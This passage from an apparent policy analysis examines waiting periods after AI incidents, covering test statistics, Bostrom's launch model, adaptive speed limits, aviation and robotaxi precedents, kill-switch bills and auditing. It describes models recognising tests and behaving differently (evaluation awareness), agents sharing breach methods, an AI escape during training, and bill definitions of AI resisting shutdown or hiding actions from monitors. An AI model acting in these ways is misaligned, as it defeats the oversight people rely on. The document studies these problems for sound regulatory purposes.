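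Failed attempts can also build on one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps, such as acquiring resources without permission. Testers start the agent at each step, and failure is the result they want. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails ten times at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent over up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. The agents in the July breach shared what they had learned on a message board, which is closer to keeping progress.

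Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that multiplying the success rates of individual steps is misleading when the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose an agent can complete both steps of a task whenever an old password still works, and neither step otherwise. If the password works 1 percent of the time, testers will find a 1 percent success rate at each step. Treating the steps as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, but the real chance is 1 in 100.

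### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested ("evaluation awareness") and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 session records. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models tested.

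Research conflicts on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In other experiments it cites, researchers changed how willingly models complied with harmful requests by altering the models' internal representation of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's statement that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites work that found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

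*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. If an observation period could end only after that assessment, it would continue indefinitely.

Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 6,000 of 30,000 clean test runs are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the rule-of-three bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Runs at the 200 firms avoid this problem because they are real work, but a failure that nobody notices there looks like a clean run. If monitors catch only half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs support the same bound as about 15,000 runs in which every failure would be caught.

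### Bostrom's model with tests

The version of Bostrom's model described earlier assumes that the decision-maker knows the risk when a powerful AI system is ready. In another version, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work reduces the risk on the same schedule in both versions. In the second, each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

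The decision-maker then updates the probability of each starting level by Bayes' rule. They multiply each probability by 1 − r after a pass or by r after a failure, where r is the current risk at that level, then rescale all seven to add up to 1. In the numerical version, the decision-maker chooses about every 18 days whether to launch or wait.

On Bostrom's schedule, risk first falls at 70 percent a year, so the first test comes after about 68 days, when the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The second test comes after about seven months, so a 90-day wait would include only the first. A fixed rule would release the system on day 90 with an estimated risk of about 22 percent if it had passed and 60 percent if it had failed.

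The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom compares this with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same uncertainty but has no tests. Testing improves the expected outcome in his scenarios, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. Testing can't make the expected outcome worse, because a decision-maker could always ignore the results and choose the best fixed date. The advantage in his figures looks small, partly because the tests are rare and crude. They can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

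The model assumes honest tests, a known rate of safety progress and a single decision-maker who follows the best policy. Bostrom says that the value of testing depends on whether the results change what decision-makers do. If a captured regulator, one that serves the company it oversees, reported half of all failures as passes, the risk after a reported pass at the first test would be 34 percent instead of 24. If an AI system recognised the tests and always passed, the risk would stay at 40 percent, however many tests it took. A slow regulator also loses some of the advantage, because a system that passes on day 68 may still have to wait months for the paperwork.

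### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator that can control how fast a company expands a technology instead of choosing one launch date. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. People learn more both by expanding it and by waiting at the present scale. Expanding risks irreversibly spreading a harmful technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

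The company may know more than the regulator. It may also be more willing to take risks, because it keeps a larger share of very large gains or doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed caps or other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, given that the company could have learned anything privately and could have any appetite for risk.

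Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets the largest scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and the company may expand up to that limit or stay below it. The limit then changes with new evidence. The argument for this has two steps:

- If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator choosing the scale directly. This puts a ceiling on what any rule can guarantee.
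- If the company does know more, it might choose to stay below the limit. Since it likes risk more than society does, anything that persuades it to hold back would also be a good enough reason for society. So society does at least as well as when the regulator chooses the scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there is a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that has the same guarantee and that the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. If strong evidence on day 40 of a 90-day freeze showed that the agent was safe, a regulator that cared about patients would want to release it, so the date would hold only if the law gave the regulator no power to change it. This complicates the case for a fixed date, because a law that keeps the regulator from giving in to pressure also keeps it from acting on good evidence.

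The guarantee assumes that the regulator knows society's interests, observes the scale of use and can enforce the limit perfectly. It also assumes that the company can't reduce the scale later, which is more realistic for an open model that people have downloaded than for an agent that the developer can switch off. Finally, it assumes that the company's payoff rises and falls with society's. The company may escape much of the harm from a bad technology, but the assumption excludes cases where it profits from a product that harms other people, which are a common reason for regulating companies.

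"Worst case" refers only to the company's knowledge and appetite for risk. It doesn't cover a captured regulator, one that takes six months to change a limit, or a race between several companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. They also wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI systems had not yet caused significant harm and that a pause proposed in 2023 now looked premature. The Hugging Face breach followed within weeks, and news of that kind should lower an adaptive limit.

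### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a wait that ended when set conditions were met. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA let the model keep flying while Boeing revised the software, but told airlines to update the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had done so.

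The grounding lasted 616 days, until 18 November 2020, and the FAA never set an end date. In December 2019 its head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that its timetable for returning the aircraft to service was unrealistic. FAA pilots test-flew the aircraft in the summer of 2020, and Dickson flew it himself that September.

The FAA's final order required airlines to make these changes before an aircraft could carry passengers again:

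- install software that compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and that pilots can always overpower
- install a working alert for disagreement between the sensors
- separate certain wires in the tail controls
- adopt revised emergency procedures
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving this to Boeing's staff.

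A 90-day rule would have worked badly here. If the FAA had grounded the aircraft for 90 days after the first crash, the grounding would have ended on 27 January 2019, 42 days before the second crash and before Boeing had finished the software. A 90-day period starting from the actual grounding would have ended on 11 June 2019, about two weeks before the FAA disclosed that simulator tests had found another flaw in the flight-control system.

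Critics objected to the timing of the FAA's decision and to how the agency reached it. Relatives of people who died in the Ethiopian crash said the FAA was returning the aircraft to service too soon. FlyersRights, a passenger group, sued the FAA for technical documents it had withheld as confidential business information, arguing that independent experts needed them to check the repair. Ed Pierson, a former manager at the 737 factory, argued in January 2021 that regulators had concentrated on the software and neglected faults in production. The FAA also decided whether the repair was good enough, although a US House committee had already criticised it for weak oversight of the original certification, much of which it had delegated to Boeing employees.

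Exit conditions protect only against the problems that investigators think to include. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. This manufacturing fault was separate from MCAS, whose repair seems to have held, but it gave weight to Pierson's criticism.

The comparison also understates the difficulty for AI. Investigators had the crash data and could trace how a false sensor reading led to each crash. An aircraft doesn't behave differently because it is on a certification flight.

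### Hybrid rules and the 90-day example

Regulators can combine a date with evidence in several ways. To compare them, suppose an outside examiner will release the freight agent only after it passes two tests. First, the examiner must reproduce the deletion with the old version but be unable to reproduce it with the repaired one. The repaired agent must then complete 300,000 runs without a failure at the 200 existing firms, which takes 30 days and rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000.

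The clean runs alone would not confirm that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would complete them without a failure 37 percent of the time. They are mainly useful for finding anything the repair has broken.

The table shows when the hospitals could start if engineers finish the repair on 12 March, and if they need until 10 August.

| Rule | Repair on 12 March | Repair on 10 August |
|---|---|---|
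| Fixed 90 days | 30 May | 30 May, with the fault still present |
| Release on evidence alone | 11 April | 9 September |
| Minimum wait plus tests | 30 May | 9 September |
| Automatic 30-day extensions | 30 May | 27 September |
| Early release by an independent body | 11 April | 30 May, with the fault still present |
| Staged expansion after the tests | One hospital on 11 April, all ten on 30 May | One hospital on 9 September, all ten on 28 October |

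**A minimum wait plus tests** prevents release of the faulty agent on 30 May. It saves no time when engineers find the cause early, but hidden damage may surface during the extra weeks. If the agent is little used, the test delays release more than the minimum wait does. With 20 firms making 1,000 runs a day between them, the 300,000 runs required after a March repair would take until 6 January of the following year. The law would then need to let the examiner accept other evidence. Otherwise, a little-used product could stay frozen long after a widely used one with the same fault.

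**An automatic extension** keeps the freeze in place if the examiner has made no finding by day 90. In the example, 30-day extensions make the hospitals wait until 27 September even though the agent passes on 9 September. Ending the freeze on the day of the finding would remove that delay. A slow regulator harms the public less under this rule than under OpenAI's proposed deadline, which lets the developer deploy if the regulator misses it. But this rule harms the developer more, and it allows the endless postponement that Bostrom describes. A limit of three extensions would force a decision on 28 August to restrict the agent, withdraw it or release it with published reasons. Examiners should also have to set the number of runs in advance, because if they could keep extending until the agent had a clean month, they would eventually pass an agent that nobody had repaired.

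**Early release by an independent body** saves 49 days if the repair is ready in March. But if the body can't also extend the wait, the faulty agent still goes to the hospitals on 30 May even if the cause is unknown. Early release also gives the developer someone to pressure, which a fixed date avoids. The body's members should not depend on the developer for fees or future jobs, and they should publish the evidence behind each early release. Critics of the 737 MAX decision asked for that kind of disclosure.

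**Staged expansion** is the closest of these to an adaptive speed limit. Suppose one hospital starts on 11 April, two more join on 1 May and the other seven on 30 May. By then the first three have made 5,350 runs. If none of those runs fails, hospital-specific failures more common than about 1 in 1,800 runs can be ruled out, assuming that the three hospitals resemble the rest. With all ten hospitals using the agent, a failure at that rate would occur about every four days. Three hospitals would still be unlikely to reveal the original fault, so evidence about it has to come from the engineers and the 200 firms.

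A regulator can combine these designs. It could set a minimum of 30 days, extend the freeze automatically until the examiner makes a finding, and then admit the hospitals in stages. How much discretion the examiner should have depends on how much people trust it. If they have doubts, the law could let the examiner extend the freeze on its own but require a second body's agreement to shorten it. This would reduce the damage a captured examiner could do, but it would sometimes delay the release of a safe agent.

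## How a waiting period could be enforced

To enforce an observation period, a government needs the legal power to order the wait, a way to check whether the developer is complying, penalties larger than the gain from breaking the rule, and a way for developers to appeal. Some governments have part of this for AI, and legislators have proposed more.

### Public products, internal models and released weights

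How hard a waiting period is to enforce depends on where the model runs. The freight agent runs on servers that its developer controls, and the 200 firms connect to it. The developer can stop new sign-ups by changing one setting in its accounts system. An outside inspector can check compliance by trying to sign up as a new customer, comparing invoices from March and April, or asking the hospitals whether the agent is handling patients' records.

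A model used only inside a company has no customers who could report a breach, so the inspector needs the developer's own records of which models ran, how often, and which systems they could reach. OpenAI's control system, introduced in November, must approve every research job it covers and could put much of this in one log. The inspector would still have to confirm that no computers were running outside that system. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must already send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A 90-day freeze could end before the next summary arrived.

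Once a developer has released a model's weights, an order to the developer cannot stop other people from running their copies. If the freight agent were an open model, a 201st firm could install it in April without telling anyone. Officials could still forbid the developer to publish improved versions, order commercial hosts to stop offering the model, and forbid hospitals to use it. These measures would work on organisations with something to lose, but would do little to stop a criminal who has a copy from using it.

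For open models, the waiting period has to come before release, because published weights can't be withdrawn. A rule could allow a developer to publish weights only after the model had run on the developer's own servers for 90 days without a serious incident. Outside researchers would get the model later, and a rare fault could still appear after release.

### Powers to order a halt

The most detailed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to act after a "covered incident". The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In August Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

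The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A covered incident can be any of four things:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
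- its developer or operator loses control of it, for example because it changes its own safety restrictions without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a hacking test. The 20 September escape happened in a training run, which the exclusion doesn't mention.

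The bill asks the secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to limit a system's speed or number of users, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, switch customers to an earlier version, or shut it down. An order to take any of these steps must be proportionate to the incident. The developer must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied, and the secretary must verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. A freeze on new customers would probably fit within these powers. But the bill sets no minimum or maximum length for an order, so each secretary would have to decide whether two days, 90 days or some other period is appropriate.

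The FRONTIER Act, also still a bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Licensed private auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model (Sexton 2026, *Check Before Launch*). This power would extend to models still in development, so it would cover internal work more clearly than a rule about sales would.

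California has so far produced only recommendations. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch and outside safety audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked state agencies to reconsider both ideas after the hacking incidents of 2026. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, recommends letting officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

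That last condition makes the power unsuitable for an observation period. Suppose the state halted the freight agent on 1 March and engineers removed its access to the database that evening. The danger would no longer be imminent, so the state would have to lift the order on 2 March, with the cause still unexplained. UA.News reports that the state's emergency office would have to investigate after each order, but deployment could expand during the investigation. To keep the hospitals waiting until 30 May, California would need a separate power to restrict a system after an emergency ends.

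The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts, and legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

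Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. It could use Article 93 to keep a model from new European customers for 90 days, though the article doesn't require a waiting period or set its length. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could continue most internal work during the restriction.

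### The 18-day hold on Claude Fable 5

Export law has produced the closest thing so far to a compulsory hold on an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. An analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

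The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. According to Sexton, another company had found the jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

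The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) describes them as stronger cybersecurity safeguards and closer cooperation with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

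Sexton criticizes the administration for neither explaining its decision nor describing what had made the model safe. Lutnick's post and the reported commitments give a rough idea of how the hold ended, but they don't include a test result or finding an outsider could check. Sexton also asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's model the same way. According to DW, the government did ask OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but this was a request.

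The hold shows that a government can stop a major product within hours if the developer obeys and controls the servers. It had serious defects as an observation period, because it withdrew the product, so nobody could learn from customers' use, and because officials published no exit condition in advance. Export law was also poorly suited to the purpose. If all 200 firms in the freight example employed only American citizens, the developer could still sign up more firms like them under such an order. The order would also do little to restrict an open model, because US export rules generally exempt software that its owner has already published.

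According to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner, Lieu has similarly complained that the Commerce Department had to resort awkwardly to an export law because no rule simply allowed it to stop a model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Cruise's driverless permits

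California has used licensing to stop a different kind of AI system. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a human driver.

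The legal position was much simpler than in the Fable case. Cruise needed a permit to operate driverless cars on public roads, so the DMV could stop it by suspending the permit. People on the street could also see whether a car had a driver. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. In August, after a collision with a fire engine, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its active driverless fleet during the investigation.

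The DMV said it ordered the suspension mainly because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said that at a meeting on 3 October it saw video only up to the first stop, and that it received the full recording ten days later, after learning about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting.

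Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The report concluded that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. No one from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. The investigators found poor judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but not a deliberate plan to deceive them. Since Cruise paid for the report, that last finding deserves some caution.

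An AI regulator could avoid much of this argument by requiring a written account and the original logs at the start of an observation period. It should not have to rely on a presentation by the company, which knows much more about the incident and has a product to protect. A slow or incomplete report can also leave a system in use, as happened in the 22 days between the accident and the suspension.

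The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permits had no end date. The DMV listed the steps Cruise had to take before it could reapply, and said it would approve an application only when it was satisfied. A 90-day suspension would have ended on 22 January 2024, three days before the company published the investigators' report. Cruise never recovered its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

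The California suspension didn't apply in other states, although Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later. AI services cross state lines more easily than cars do. California could freeze the freight agent for firms in the state, but a hospital in Nevada could start using it unless Nevada or the federal government acted too.

The main powers would apply to a 90-day freeze as follows.

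| Power | Status | When officials may act | Use for a 90-day freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | After a covered incident | Probably possible if proportionate |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | After a report of imminent catastrophic risk | Could restrict a model, including during development |
| California report | Recommendation | During an imminent threat | Poor fit, because the order ends when the danger passes |
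| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | Where a restriction is necessary and appropriate | Possible for European sales, but not for most internal research |
| US export controls | Law | On national security grounds | Directly restrict only foreign access |
| California driverless permits | Law for vehicles | If a vehicle is unsafe or a company misrepresents its safety | Possible, but the DMV sets no end date |

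### Penalties and appeals

A developer will be tempted to break a freeze if the expected penalty is smaller than the profit from new customers. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a penalty of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeys an emergency order, or $1.8 billion over 90 days. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the maximum daily penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue.

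A large developer that could make more than $20 million a day by expanding could profit from disobedience even while paying the maximum fine. The bill therefore also lets the secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt and could face much heavier sanctions. Under the EU's AI Act, penalties increase with the size of the company. The Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

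The American bill allows penalties of up to $2 million a day for other violations, including failure to report a covered incident within 15 days. At the maximum rate, it would take 150 days to reach the $300 million penalty calculated earlier for a concealed incident. California's existing law, SB 53, also has a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General can enforce (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

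Losing permission to operate can hurt a company more than a fine. After the 2023 accident, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was small for a company that had been spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, and far less than its permits were worth.

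An appeal against a 90-day wait is useful only if it is quick. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that receives an order on 2 March has until 4 March to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force during this time. If the secretary hasn't decided within five days, the law treats the request as refused, and the developer has until 1 May to go to a federal appeals court. Even if the developer went to court in the first week, an ordinary appeal could easily outlast the observation period. Under the California proposal, an order would also take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

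Keeping a freeze in force during an appeal seems reasonable, because existing customers keep their service and the developer loses mainly new business. A shutdown is harder to justify without a quick hearing, since 200 firms may depend on the agent. In both cases the developer needs written reasons. Anthropic could not have effectively challenged the technical basis of the Fable order, because the letter it received didn't describe that basis.

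### What an inspector has to observe

An inspector's work depends on what the rule restricts. Gan compares six rules for slowing AI development and lists what someone would have to observe to enforce each.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What an enforcer must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares of computing power to customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and its published safety research |
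| Pause with all computing power serving customers | Stop capability and safety research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Move computing power from capability research to safety research | That dedicated capability research has stopped, and that the safety work is real |
| Lag on models used for research | Use only a model from some months earlier for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
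| Safety floor | Move some computing power from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and its published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard below a limit | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The items in the last column range from records that an accountant could check to a hazard that nobody can measure directly. A freeze on deployment, which Gan doesn't include, would be among the easier rules to enforce. The inspector has to check the number of customers, the number of runs and the agent's permissions, all of which the developer already records for billing and security. Enforcement becomes harder if the rule also bans "higher-stakes tasks", because a customer could use an unchanged agent for more dangerous work. A firm that used the agent to schedule deliveries in March could use it to dispatch ambulances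 in April without asking for a new account or permission.

Outside auditors need enough access to check these records. AI Futures Project describes increasing levels of access, from public information and set questions, to an employee's access to company systems, to auditors based inside the company and devices that monitor network traffic. Billing records and a few test accounts may be enough to check a freeze on public products. To check a company's use of internal models, auditors would probably need to be inside the company, where they could compare the official logs with what its researchers were doing.

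Such auditors may hesitate to report a company whose cooperation they need. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The state report therefore suggests licensing auditors, revoking the licences of any that lose their independence, and considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for independent verifiers and until 1 December 2027 for key work on a registry of AI auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

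Employees can reveal what auditors miss. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, together with legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power. This works best when many people know about a breach. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is

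1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 percent. If only five people know, it is about 10 percent. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so the chances are not really independent. SB 53 already protects employees who disclose serious risks, and the November report would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

Cloud providers are another source of evidence. Many developers rent computing power, and the provider knows how many chips they use, when they use them, and how much electricity the chips draw. It can also cut off a developer that violates an order. But it usually can't see what the chips are calculating, and it may have reasons to protect a large customer. Some of the largest cloud companies have also invested in AI developers or compete with them. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to supply this evidence or cut off access.

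### Training runs and capability research

A large training run is easier for an inspector to detect than ongoing capability research. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and those chips constantly exchange data. Stopping it leaves a clear gap in the records of power, network traffic and scheduled jobs. Capability research also includes small experiments, better software, new training data and ideas written on a whiteboard.

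Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, and the inspector can account for all but 5 percent, or 10.8 million. A training run that needed 50,000 chips for 60 days would take 72 million chip-hours, far more than the amount unaccounted for. But 10.8 million chip-hours would be enough for 10,800 experiments of 1,000 chip-hours each. The inspector could say with some confidence that no such training run took place, but not that capability research had stopped.

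Training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate attempts at a task, which looks similar. A company could also ask an outside firm to generate the attempts and send back the best ones. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data. It also suggests developing software proofs and monitoring hardware that would let inspectors check what a data centre is doing, although monitoring network traffic could threaten customers' privacy.

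AI systems could help human auditors read the logs. AI Futures Project points out that inspectors can erase an AI system's memory afterwards, so the system would be less likely than a human auditor to leak trade secrets. But inspectors shouldn't use the frozen model or one closely related to it, since either might have the fault they are trying to find.

Inspectors can avoid most of these problems if the rule doesn't cover training, but the problems return if it covers internal deployment. An inspector who finds the frozen model writing code for researchers has to decide whether this is a banned expansion, a permitted repair or work it was already doing on 1 March. A list of the model's permitted tasks on the trigger date would make that decision easier.

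### Checking another country

Verification is harder between countries, because one country can't send a court order to another's developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, under which each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited computer clusters.

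Gan models how much monitoring such an agreement would need. The important quantity is the response window, the time a country has to react after the other secretly resumes development. This window shrinks during a pause because both countries keep building data centres. A shorter window makes inspections more expensive because inspectors have to find violations faster. If they discover a violation at a constant monthly rate r, the chance that they find it within W months is 1 − e^(−rW), so if W halves, r must double to keep that chance the same.

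In Gan's example, the window starts at 12 months. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months and monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, an agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains and how fast it can catch up. For a single 90-day pause, setting up inspections would probably be the larger obstacle, since negotiating access to data centres could easily take longer than the pause.

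### What voluntary accords can enforce

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies to police themselves. Its main elements, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable.

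These arrangements could help a company keep a promise it still wants to keep. A board committee could stop a release that the product team supports, and an auditor could discover that staff were ignoring a freeze. If the auditor could publish its findings, customers and investors might react. But the accord gives no official the power to make a company wait, and it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. A company can also change its mind, as Anthropic, a signatory, did when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

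Other laws can sometimes give a voluntary promise legal force. If a developer told customers that it would not expand an agent for 90 days and then secretly expanded it anyway, the US Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as a deceptive business practice. A hospital could write the same promise into its contract and sue if the developer broke it. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission make a provider's commitments on a serious systemic risk legally binding.

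The commitments that ended the Fable hold were also partly voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its most advanced models were unavailable and the government could refuse to restore access. The September accord has no comparable sanction. If a signatory's agent deleted a freight company's records on 1 March, the signatory could announce a 90-day wait, and its auditor could check the number of customers each week. But if the signatory cancelled the wait on day 20, the accord would give the auditor no way to stop the hospitals from starting to use the agent in April.
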